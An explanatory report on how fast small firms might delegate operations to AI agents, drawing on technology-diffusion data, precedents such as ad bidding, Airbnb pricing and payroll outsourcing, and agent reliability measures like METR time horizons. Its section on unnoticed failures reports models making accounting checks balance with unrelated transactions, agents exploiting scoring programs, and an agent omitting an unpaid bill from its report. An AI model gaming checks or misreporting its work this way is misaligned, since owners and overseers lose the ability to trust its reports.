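A ceiling of 32% makes the speed equal in both intervals, but this estimate is not very reliable. If the 2025 rate had been 22% instead of 20.2%, the same calculation would have given 74%. AI use has already passed 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. In construction, where adoption has lagged, it grew 59% in 2025, compared with 42% for firms overall. The three annual figures show that AI use is spreading several times faster than cloud services did, but they are too few to estimate the ceiling well.

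### New firms and old firms

Adoption of AI services appears to have accelerated even more sharply in JPMorganChase's bank records. Researchers there grouped firms by founding year and counted the months until 10% of each group had ever paid for an AI service. The 2019 cohort took 77 months. The next five cohorts took 62, 51, 37, 23 and 15 months, and the 2025 cohort took six.

Much of this difference arises because the months are counted from when each cohort started. For firms that opened in mid-2019, about 41 of the 77 months had passed by the time generative AI reached the public in November 2022. If each cohort is assumed to have started in the middle of its year, all of them crossed 10% between about June and the end of 2025. Old and new firms reached that level at roughly the same time, once a cheap product they wanted was available.

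Firms that started in 2024 and 2025 were more likely to pay for AI in their first month than earlier firms were. The share was 1.2% for firms that started in 2019 and stayed below 2% for every cohort up to 2023, then rose to 4.1% for 2024 and 6.5% for 2025.

New firms can raise a national adoption rate even if no existing firm changes anything. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 10% use some technology. Each year 80 firms close and 80 open. Users and non-users are equally likely to close, and 40% of the new firms use the technology from the start. After five years, 66% of the original firms remain and newer firms make up the other 34%. The overall rate has doubled to 20%, although no firm has adopted the technology after opening. An annual survey would show steady growth, and a forecaster might wrongly conclude that existing firms were adopting it.

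The replacement of old firms by new ones can't explain the growth in AI payments so far. Among all firms in JPMorganChase's sample, the share that had ever paid for AI rose from 5.2% in January 2023 to 17.7% in December 2025, which is equivalent to taking about five years to go from 10% to 50%. New firms started well below that average, so existing firms must have accounted for much of the growth. Delegation to agents could depend more on new firms, because someone opening a plumbing business can choose booking software with an agent in it on the first day, while an established firm may have to replace a system its staff know well.

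AI adoption also varies widely by sector. At the end of 2025, 39.3% of small information businesses had paid for AI, compared with 8.9% in construction, which includes plumbers.

### First use and intensity of use

All of the curves above measure adoption, which economists call the extensive margin, and not depth of use, the intensive margin. In Comin and Mestieri's example of payment cards, the number of card transactions per person equals the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder. Either can grow without the other. The same is true of delegation. If 20% of small firms had an agent that sent invoices without approval, and each used it for a tenth of its invoices, agents would send 2% of all small firms' invoices, assuming that all firms sent similar numbers.

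The logistic curve describes first use of a technology well but total use badly. Comin and Mestieri report a test of the curve on data that include how intensively technologies are used, such as electricity output or phones per person. The curve fitted poorly in 53% of the 3,921 technology-country pairs for which the test was meaningful. The most common reason was that total use had no fixed ceiling, because people who already had televisions, cars or computers kept buying more. On a logarithmic scale, total use tended to rise steeply at first and then more gently.

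Computer use at work seems to have spread more slowly than computer ownership among small firms. Figures cited by JPMorganChase show computer use at work at 20% three years after the IBM PC went on sale in 1981, and at 70% after 22 years. That implies about 19 years from 10% to 50%, roughly twice as long as small firms seem to have taken to get their first computer. A builder with one office computer counted as an adopter, but construction firms with fewer than 25 employees spent $83 per worker on computers in 1998, compared with $367 for all firms of that size.

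In 2022, 20.8% of small EU enterprises sold online, and online orders brought in 8.1% of the turnover of all small enterprises. If the online sellers were of average size, they took about 39% of their revenue online, and less if they were larger than average. So a typical online seller probably still got most of its business by phone, by email or in person. If small firms use agents as partially as these firms sold online, many might fail the one-function test, which requires an agent to complete more than half of a function's transactions.

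Intensity can also fall. Online sales reached 19.8% of all EU enterprises' turnover in 2019 and 2020 and were down to 18.0% in 2022.

Over the long run, countries have converged in how soon they adopt new technologies but diverged in how intensively they use them. Comin and Mestieri estimated that 25 technologies took an average of 44 years to reach a country after their invention. Newer technologies arrived sooner, and poorer countries narrowed the gap, but differences in intensity of use were larger for newer inventions. Comin and Mestieri's earlier paper, *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covered 15 technologies and 166 countries, also found no convergence in intensity. These are comparisons between countries, so they don't prove anything about small and large firms, but they make it unsafe to assume that firms which adopt AI early will soon use it heavily.

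### Which cases resemble delegation

| Technology | Firms covered | Share using it | Years from 10% to 50%, with a 100% ceiling | Resemblance to delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | US, up to 500 employees | 76% in 1998 | 6 to 10, with an assumed starting share | Weak: staff operate the tool |
| Internet access | US, 1 to 25 employees | 67% in 2001 | About 6, based on use at work in firms of all sizes | Weak: staff operate the tool |
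| Online selling | EU, 10 or more people | 16.4% in 2012, 22.9% in 2022 | 53 | Strong: software accepts orders |
| Cloud services | EU, 10 or more people | 17.8% in 2014, 52.7% in 2025 | 15 | Partial: an outside company holds the data, but staff make the decisions |
| ERP software | EU, 10 to 49 people | 41% in 2025 | Unknown | Partial: the firm has to reorganize its work |
| AI use | OECD countries, small firms | 7% in 2023, 17.5% in 2025 | 4 | Weak: mostly drafts and advice |
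| Paid AI services | US, Chase business customers | 5.2% in January 2023, 17.7% in December 2025 | 5 | Weak: a payment does not show permissions |

The technologies that spread fastest left every decision with the staff. Of the three technologies, online selling is the most like delegating operations to an agent, because a web shop can accept an order and commit the firm to deliver before anyone there has seen it. But its software follows fixed rules, and the owner sets the prices in advance. Letting an agent decide whether a customer deserves a refund requires more trust. Automated pricing and advertising tools, which already make decisions of that kind for some small firms, are a closer comparison than online selling.

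Online selling may nevertheless be too pessimistic a guide to how small firms will adopt agents. The share of firms selling online could have stayed low more because of what they sell than because they were reluctant to let software act. Hotels and other accommodation businesses took 35.5% of their turnover through websites and apps in 2022, while retailers took 11.1%. A plumber has to repair a boiler on site, and a small manufacturer with six regular customers has little use for an online shop. But almost every employer answers messages, sends invoices and pays bills, so more firms have work they could delegate to an agent than have something to sell online.

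Even forecasts for the next few years depend on which technology agents are compared with. If 2% of small firms have an agent at level 3 or above in late 2026, and the ceiling is 100%, the share would reach 10% in early 2030 at the pace of AI use, in 2038 at the pace of cloud services and after 2065 at the pace of online selling. A lower ceiling makes much less difference at this stage. At the pace of AI use, a ceiling of 25% would delay the 10% mark only until late 2030.

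## Pricing, advertising and payroll: operations small firms already hand over

For years, small firms have let software and outside companies make decisions for them. More than 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, and probably 40% to 50% of American employers pay another company to run their payroll. Using these services is more like delegating to an AI agent than buying a computer or opening a web shop, because the owner no longer makes each decision that commits the firm's money. Still, many Airbnb hosts left a free pricing tool switched off, even though it raised revenue for those who used it.

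### Advertising: a goal, a budget and thousands of bids

Google sells search ads by auction, with a new auction each time someone searches for, say, an emergency plumber. Advertisers used to set a bid for each keyword by hand or with simple rules, such as raising the bid when the ad appeared too rarely. According to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, many had time to adjust only some of their keywords in each round. With automated bidding, the advertiser chooses a goal and a budget, and Google's system sets a separate bid for every auction. The system also learns from results across the whole account, which Google says helps it bid on phrases that few people search for.

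Suppose the plumbing firm budgets $600 a month and asks for as many bookings as possible. The system might enter 5,000 auctions, buy 200 clicks at $3 each and produce 15 bookings, so each booking costs $40 in advertising. Nobody approves any of the 5,000 bids, but the firm can't lose more than its budget, and the owner can easily compare $40 with the profit on a typical job. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also sells ads by auction. By default, its system chooses the bids once the advertiser has set an objective and a budget.

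The figure of more than 80% comes from Google. It counts advertisers rather than spending, so a plumber has the same weight as an airline, and most of the advertisers counted are probably small. It leaves out firms that buy no Google ads. Because it is a single undated figure, it doesn't show how fast advertisers adopted automation and can't be compared with the adoption curves for computers or cloud services. It also combines advertisers who chose automation with those who accepted the setting they were given. On Meta, a new advertiser delegates bidding by keeping the default setting.

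High use doesn't prove that automated bidding is profitable. Google (2025) reports that campaigns using one newer feature, Smart Bidding Exploration, get an average of 19% more conversions (sales, bookings or other results the advertiser wants). Visionary Marketing (2026), a British agency, points out that all such figures come from Google's internal data, with no independent audit.

The same feature shows how a system's authority can grow after an owner grants it a narrow role. Smart Bidding Exploration lets the system relax the advertiser's target return to find new customers. In June 2026 Google extended it to more types of campaign, as MediaPost's *Google Ads, Platforms See Major Bidding Changes* reported. Other Google tools now choose whom to target and rewrite the ad's text.

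Automated bidding is at level 3 on the delegation scale. This is consistent with the estimate that only about 2% of small firms have an agent at that level, because a system that makes one kind of decision inside one platform isn't an agent. But many owners evidently tolerate software that spends their money without case-by-case approval.

### Pricing: a useful tool that many hosts declined

Airbnb's Smart Pricing tool adjusts a listing's nightly price to demand, within a minimum and maximum that the host sets. Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School and three colleagues compared hosts who switched it on with hosts who didn't. Among hosts who used it, nightly prices fell by 5.7% on average and daily revenue rose by 8.6%, which implies roughly 15% more booked nights.

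Rental Scale-Up, a trade site for holiday lets, describes adoption of Airbnb's pricing tool as low. Tech Brew (2021) reported that Black hosts were 41% less likely than white hosts to switch it on. Among hosts who used the tool, it reduced the earnings gap between Black and white hosts by 71%. Across all hosts the gap widened, because Black hosts gained more from the tool but used it less. Nobody has established why they used it less. In INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue Fails to Enhance Revenue Equality*, Zhang speculates that hosts with advanced degrees are better at setting prices without help, and suggests that Airbnb promote the tool to Black hosts in poorer neighbourhoods.

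Airbnb told Tech Brew that the number of active US listings using Smart Pricing had grown by more than 50% in three years, during which the company was teaching hosts about the tool's benefits. That is about 14% a year, which is slow for a free tool that takes a few clicks to switch on. Some of the growth may come from an increase in the total number of listings.

Some hosts had a sound reason to refuse the tool. A host who charges $100 a night and fills 15 nights a month takes in $1,500. With the average changes in Zhang's study, the same host would charge $94.30, fill about 17 nights and take in $1,629. The extra $129 requires just over two more nights of cleaning, laundry and messages. If the host values the money and time spent on each extra night at more than about $57, the tool makes the host worse off.

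Huang (2021), in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, found this conflict in a wider study of Airbnb prices. Using changes in the site's interface and a model of the market, Huang estimated that the effort and difficulty of setting prices cost hosts between 0% and 15% of their profit. Airbnb's algorithm doesn't solve the problem because it maximizes revenue and doesn't account for the high value of hosts' time. In Huang's model, almost all of the loss disappears if the platform sets how prices vary from night to night and the host sets their overall level. An owner can therefore get most of the benefit of delegation while keeping the one decision that depends on something only the owner knows. The plumbing firm could similarly let an agent vary its call-out fee with demand while the owner sets the average.

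Airbnb is building its own AI pricing model. According to Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model*, the company encourages hosts to change their settings by promising visibility. For example, it tells them that listings with a new weekly discount appeared in 22% more searches. If Airbnb promotes the new model the same way, hosts may adopt it because they fear ranking lower in searches, whatever they think of its prices.

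### Pricing against rivals

On Amazon, small sellers can buy software that changes their prices whenever a competitor's price changes. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, collected four months of data on all sellers of 1,641 best-selling products. Sellers don't disclose that they use such software, so the researchers looked for those whose prices changed often and closely followed a reference point, such as the lowest price on offer. They identified more than 500 sellers this way.

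Besides saving labour, these sellers were much more likely to appear in Amazon's "buy box", the panel with the button that most shoppers click, even when their prices were higher, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers find that Amazon might not always be pitching you the best prices*. A seller who still set prices by hand could lose sales to a more expensive rival. Small businesses that answer customers by phone may come under similar pressure if competitors' agents confirm bookings at midnight.

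Simple pricing rules can also go badly wrong when they respond to each other. Suppose one seller's software always prices a $50 book 27% above a rival's price, and the rival's software always prices it 0.2% below the first seller's. Each round raises both prices by about 27%, and after 20 rounds the book costs more than $5,700. Neither program has malfunctioned, but either seller could have stopped the spiral by setting a maximum price.

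The best evidence on how pricing software affects a whole market comes from German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price, because they didn't know which stations had bought the software. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so they used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

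Profit margins rose only at stations with local competition, which suggests that the software raised profits by softening competition rather than by predicting demand better. An earlier version of the study, circulated by Assad and three co-authors in 2020, put the increase at 9%. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also discuss the risk that a software supplier could act as a hub for collusion among the businesses that use it.

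This is a weaker precedent for small firms than Airbnb or Amazon. A brand's headquarters often influences what its stations use, so an independent owner may not have made the choice. In two-station markets, the first adopter also gained nothing until the other station adopted too, so there is little reason to expect the first pricing agent in a small town to pay for itself.

### Payroll: an outside company pays the staff

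A payroll company collects hours and pay rates from an employer, calculates wages and taxes, pays the staff and sends the taxes to the government. The employer supplies new information for each pay run but doesn't usually approve every tax deposit. A typical firm spends far more on payroll than on advertising, and about half of employers now delegate payroll.

No single survey has tracked the growth of payroll outsourcing. Fox News' *Most Business Owners Still Prepare Payroll by Hand* (2006) reported on a National Federation of Independent Business poll of 750 small firms, in which 20% used a payroll service and two-thirds prepared payroll in-house. Another lobby group, the National Small Business Association (NSBA), got higher figures of 44% in 2011 and 41% in both 2012 and 2015, so the share didn't grow within its own surveys. The jump between 2006 and 2011 probably owes more to the change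 of survey than to new customers, because NSBA's members tend to be older, more established businesses.

The share of employment tax filers that used a paid preparer rose slowly, from 31.9% in 2009 to 34.6% in 2011, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Early Intervention, Offers in Compromise, and Proactive Outreach Can Help Victims*. The Advocate, an independent office within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), thought the true share was probably much higher.

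By 2022, nearly three million employers used a payroll provider, according to Abril, Sridharan and Awasthy of the payroll company Gusto. That is about 47% of the country's 6.4 million employer firms. A 2026 survey by NAPEO, a trade body for outsourcing companies, found that 56% of businesses outsource payroll, but its sample isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

Much of the recent growth seems to have come from smaller employers. Members of the National Payroll Reporting Consortium, an industry group, served 1.4 million employers around 2011 and nearly two million in 2023, an increase of about 3% a year, according to the tax filing published by Intellispect. Over the same period, their clients' share of the private workforce rose only from just over a third to just over 36%.

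Payroll outsourcing took decades to reach about half of employers. In the 2006 poll, owners who kept payroll in-house said that doing so was cheaper, gave them more control and made oversight easier. William Dennis, who ran the research, said that an owner with two or three paychecks a week finds it easier to do them by hand. In NSBA's *2015 Small Business Taxation Survey* (2015), a majority of firms with more than five employees used a payroll company, which fits that explanation. About a third of those paying for the service spent more than $500 a month.

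Employers who hired a payroll company still had a surprising amount of work to do. Roughly a quarter of the employers in that survey spent six hours a month or more on payroll taxes, and the share was about the same with a payroll company as without one. Firms that outsource probably have more employees and would have spent longer doing payroll themselves. Even so, an owner who delegates a function has to supply information and answer questions.

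### Delegation without a transfer of liability

If an ordinary payroll company takes the tax money and fails to pass it on, the employer is still liable for the taxes, penalties and interest, and owners can be personally liable for some unpaid taxes, according to the IRS's *Outsourcing payroll duties*. The agency's *Outsourcing Payroll Duties Can Be a Sound Business Practice*, archived in 2008, contains the same rule.

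TIGTA's *Processes Are Needed to Link Third-Party Payers and Employers to Reduce Risks* (2015), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspector general, lists one exception, an arrangement in which the employer and its agent are both liable. A December 2014 law created another by establishing certified professional employer organizations, which handle payroll and other personnel work. Their customers can avoid liability for some payroll taxes, according to the IRS's *Outsourcing payroll and third-party payers*. But about 40% of the small firms in NSBA's surveys had outsourced payroll before that law passed, so they can't have done it to transfer liability.

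A small firm that hands over its payroll risks having the provider steal its tax payments. Between the 2007 and 2012 fiscal years, federal prosecutors charged at least 24 owners and operators of companies that had collected about $300 million in employment taxes from clients and kept it. MHL News' *IRS Issues Payroll Service Provider Warning* (2020) reported that the 2019 collapse of the provider MyPayrollHR hurt about 400 small businesses and 8,000 employees. Its president had diverted tax payments into accounts he controlled, and the employers had to make up the money. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *TAS Acts to Help After a Payroll Service Provider Embezzles* (2024) says a business in this position is, in effect, expected to pay twice.

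For any one employer, though, the risk is small. The National Taxpayer Advocate wrote in 2012 that failures over five years had left "thousands of employers" with unpaid taxes. If that means 5,000 employers, and payroll companies had at least 1.4 million clients, about one client in 1,400 suffered such a loss each year. Many owners would accept those odds to avoid a task they dislike. In a survey by the payroll company Paychex (2015), more than a third of the owners who outsourced payroll and personnel work gave peace of mind as the most important reason.

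Owners can also check an ordinary payroll company's tax deposits independently. The IRS advises them to register with the government's electronic payment system, where they can see 16 months of tax payments made in their name. They can spot a missed deposit there even if the provider's reports look perfect. If an AI agent pays the bills and also writes the weekly payment summary, the owner has no such protection unless they compare the summary with the bank statement.

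### What the successful cases have in common

| What the owner hands over | What limits the loss | How a mistake comes to light | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad bids | The budget | Cost per sale or booking, within days or weeks | Over 80% of Google's advertisers |
| Airbnb nightly prices | The host's minimum price | Bookings and revenue | Low in 2021 |
| Amazon prices | Minimum and maximum prices, if the seller sets them | Sales and margins | More than 500 sellers identified across 1,641 products |
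| Payroll | For taxes, often nothing | Government payment records, or a letter from the IRS | About 47% of employers in 2022 |

Every case has a narrow scope, so a bidding system can't hire anyone and a payroll company can't change the firm's prices. Most also have a capped loss and quick feedback. Payroll has neither, because employers could lose their tax money and learn of it months later, but delegation spread there anyway. Employers relied instead on providers with established reputations and on records that someone else kept.

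Adoption of Smart Pricing was low even though it had a narrow scope, a price floor and quick feedback. A conflict of interest may be part of the reason, since Airbnb's algorithm is designed to raise revenue, while the host also has to do the cleaning. Google has a similar conflict, because it sells the clicks that its software buys for advertisers. The difference in adoption may come from how hard the work is to do by hand. A host can set a price in a minute, but no advertiser can set a separate bid for each of 5,000 auctions. The plumbing firm's 672 monthly actions are more like the host's pricing, because the office manager already handles them.

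A general agent lacks some of these safeguards. If it has access to the inbox, calendar and bank account, one misread email could lead it to book the wrong job, order parts for it and invoice the wrong customer. A limit on each payment is also a much weaker safeguard than an advertising budget. An agent that can pay up to $500 per bill could lose $50,000 over 100 bills unless the owner also caps the monthly total. Spending limits also don't prevent an agent from promising a customer a free boiler repair.

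Owners would also never hear about some mistakes. An employee who isn't paid on Friday will say so, but a customer who gets a strange reply may call another plumber without complaining. Agents from new companies have no long record for an owner to judge, though an established payroll or accounting company could offer an agent under a name its customers already trust. It could also limit the agent to one function and the company's own software, which would make the agent much more like the services small firms already use.

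## How reliably agents complete business tasks

The best AI agents can finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a full working week, though probably only about half the time. An owner who lets an agent answer customers or pay bills needs a success rate closer to 99%, but on much shorter tasks. Nobody has measured how long a task can be before agents drop below 99%, and estimates for the best agents range from about 2 to 40 minutes, depending on the statistical model. Most of the plumbing firm's 672 monthly actions would take a person a few minutes each, so whether agents are already dependable enough for them depends on which estimate is right.

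### Small error rates add up

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to turn a customer's email into a confirmed job, such as finding the customer's record, checking which plumber is free, and looking up the call-out fee. If each step works 98% of the time and a single failure ruins the job, the agent has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of completing all 20. To get 99% of jobs right, each step would have to work 99.95% of the time.

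The chance of at least one failure also grows as an agent repeats a whole task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. A benchmark would normally report its score as 90%, but an owner who used it to book eight jobs would more likely than not have to fix at least one.

This arithmetic assumes that failures are final and independent, and neither assumption is quite true. Agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, and one that fixed half of its bad steps in the example would complete 82% of the jobs instead of 67%. Failures also cluster in particular tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third and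 had mixed results on the rest.

An agent's errors are easier for an owner to manage when they are concentrated in particular tasks. If an agent always pays the electricity bill correctly but always misreads one supplier's invoices, the owner can stop giving it that supplier's invoices. Another agent with the same average score could get random bills wrong now and then, and the owner wouldn't know which ones to withhold.

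Some benchmarks do test for repeated success. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the customer service company Sierra, an agent talks to a simulated shopper, follows the store's rules and uses tools to change an order. A program then compares the store's database with what it should contain. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it completed only about 25% of the tasks in all eight of eight attempts. If failures had been independent of one another, that figure would have been about 2%, so the clustering of failures on particular tasks made a large difference here too. Newer models score far higher, but an average score still doesn't show how their remaining failures are distributed across tasks.

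### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts every task about six times, and a program scores the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve that METR originally fitted to each agent's results:

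log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

GPT-4's 50% horizon was about four minutes, and GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking that number literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later labelled all its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

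After adding much longer tasks, METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The article doesn't give a success rate, but METR's headline figures are for 50% success.

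The best available figure for the task length at which AI models succeed 80% of the time is an extrapolation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates it at 26.7 hours for the leading models on September 1, based on the relationship between METR's time horizons and an index of scores on other benchmarks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon is better established than its level. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its earlier suite and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much errors in the human times could matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours. This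 uncertainty matters more to an owner deciding what to delegate this month than to someone forecasting AI progress.

### How short a task must be for 99% success

A horizon at 50% is of little use to a plumber, who wouldn't keep an office manager who got half the bookings wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert it into other success rates. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance. An agent that gets through a task of length h half the time gets through one of length 2h a quarter of the time, and in general:

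S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.99 gives t = h × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5), or about h/69. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. In the version of the paper that Forethought published, Ord explains this by treating a task as a series of steps, where failing at any one of them can end the attempt. The same reasoning applies to the 20-step booking, except that length here is measured in minutes instead of steps.

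The model needs only one number per agent and fitted METR's early data reasonably well. But in February 2026 Ord changed his mind, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher tested a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It has a second number, k, that lets the failure rate change as the task proceeds:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, agents fail most often near the start. The estimates for AI agents were all significantly below 1 and clustered around 0.6. Agents are therefore better than Ord had thought on tasks longer than h and worse on shorter ones, which are the most common in a small firm.

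| Success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. In Ord's example, it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, which would be roughly 40 minutes here. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible, but he calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result, since even a perfect agent would score only 99% if a bug made one task in 100 impossible.

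Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with all of these curves, which assume that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Across 26 AI systems, difficulty barely changed between software tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Much of the plumbing firm's office work falls in that range. Matching a bill to a job might take the office manager 3 minutes, and sorting out a disputed invoice 25. If office work follows the same pattern as software, an owner can't make an agent much more dependable by giving it the quicker of these jobs.

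The flat stretch could also make progress look sudden. An agent that became 99% reliable on two-minute tasks would need only a little more ability to be nearly as reliable on half-hour ones. Ord notes that k has hardly changed as models have improved, so horizons at every success rate have grown at about the same pace. If the current doubling time holds, even the pessimistic estimate of two minutes would rise to about 20 minutes within a year.

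In the plumbing firm, an agent that was right 99% of the time would send about four bad replies a month and get about one supplier payment wrong. At 90%, it would send about 40 bad replies and get about 12 payments wrong. Whether the owner could stop checking at 99% depends on how much harm a mistake does.

### Tests closer to office work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the job beyond the instructions. A plumbing firm's office manager, by contrast, knows which customer always disputes the bill and which supplier sends everything twice. METR also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when graders judge the overall quality of the work instead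 of running an automatic test.

The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plumbing business doesn't need either skill, but office work has a similar divide, since a program can check whether a bill matches an order but not whether an angry customer deserves a refund.

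Several benchmarks imitate office work more directly, though much stronger models have come out since their original scores were published. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) put agents in a simulated software company, where they had to find files and message colleagues, and the best agent finished 24% of its tasks. APEX-Agents, which the AI training company Mercor released in January 2026, uses assignments from banking, consulting and law, and the best model completed 24% on a single attempt. On the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a collection of real freelance projects, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5%. Those projects include architecture, animation and game design, so the low score is not good evidence of how well agents handle invoices.

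AccountingBench (2025), designed by the accounting software company Penrose, is much closer to a small firm's needs. It used a real company's records and required a model to close the books month after month, starting each time from the balances it had left the month before. The best models of the time began close to an accountant's figures but became less accurate as old errors carried forward. A bad reply to a customer doesn't affect the next day's replies, so bookkeeping may need a higher success rate per transaction than messaging does, even though a single misfiled receipt does less harm than a rude email.

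The newest evidence on real work comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. Research is harder than booking appointments, and an agent can fall short of a good employee and still be worth using. But the test used current models, and the people judging them knew what they needed from the work.

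AI companies' records of their own use also suggest that agents can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than extrapolation predicts. Naam calculates that his extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, and it shrinks to 33 and 41 times when he compares similar ones. Another objection to the comparison is that some real requests are impossible. If nobody could have completed 15% of them, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

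Even with those allowances, the gap between 12 minutes and a day or more is large enough to suggest that the table above overstates what agents can do in untidy work. Booking a standard boiler service is tidier than AI research, so the right figure for a plumbing firm probably lies between the two, but no test cited here measures it.

### Failures an owner would not notice

An agent that reports success after skipping or faking part of the job is much harder for an owner to deal with than one that stops and reports that it is stuck. In Penrose's test, for example, some models made the monthly checks balance by bringing in unrelated transactions, so the books would have looked finished to anyone who read only the totals.

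In METR's tests, software and staff flag runs in which an agent may have exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and several people review those runs and settle the scores. A small firm has no such reviewers. It often can't choose the model either, because it buys booking or accounting software whose vendor picks the model and can replace it later.

An agent's report can also leave something out. At the plumbing firm, a supplier's invoice might arrive as a file that won't open. The agent pays the other 119 bills and reports that the month's payments are done. The owner learns about the unpaid bill when the supplier stops deliveries. Telling the agent to list every skipped bill would help, and so would counting the bills received and the bills paid, which ordinary software can do. Counting works only where the firm knows how many items to expect, so it wouldn't catch questions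 that an agent should have asked a customer but didn't.

Omissions like this also weaken the oversight that level 3 on the delegation scale depends on. An owner who reads Friday's list of payments will spot a strange amount but can easily miss a bill that was left off the list.

### How deployed agents stay dependable

Companies that already run agents mostly keep people involved in the work. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover 86 systems in regular use or in a pilot. Of these, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The builders named reliability as their biggest challenge.

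The limit on steps makes sense because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 10 steps without error 82% of the time, and 20 steps 67% of the time. If a person corrects any mistakes after the first 10 steps, the next 10 start without earlier errors, but someone has to be there to do it. Many of these systems are at delegation level 1 or 2, although some may act within limits and have people review the results afterwards.

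Of the deployed agents, 52% served the company's own employees and 40% served outside customers. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that they had started inside the company because mistakes there did less damage and a colleague could catch them. Even in the systems for customers, an expert typically checked the output. A 12-person firm has fewer people who can check an agent's work. Its internal users are the office manager and the owner, whose time the agent was supposed to save.

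Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional contacts, and they describe the sample as the leading edge of practice. Typical companies were probably more cautious or had no agents at all. The data are also a year old. If horizons have grown tenfold since then, some teams will have raised their limits, because a builder who has watched an agent complete thousands of 10-step tasks has good reason to allow it 20 steps.

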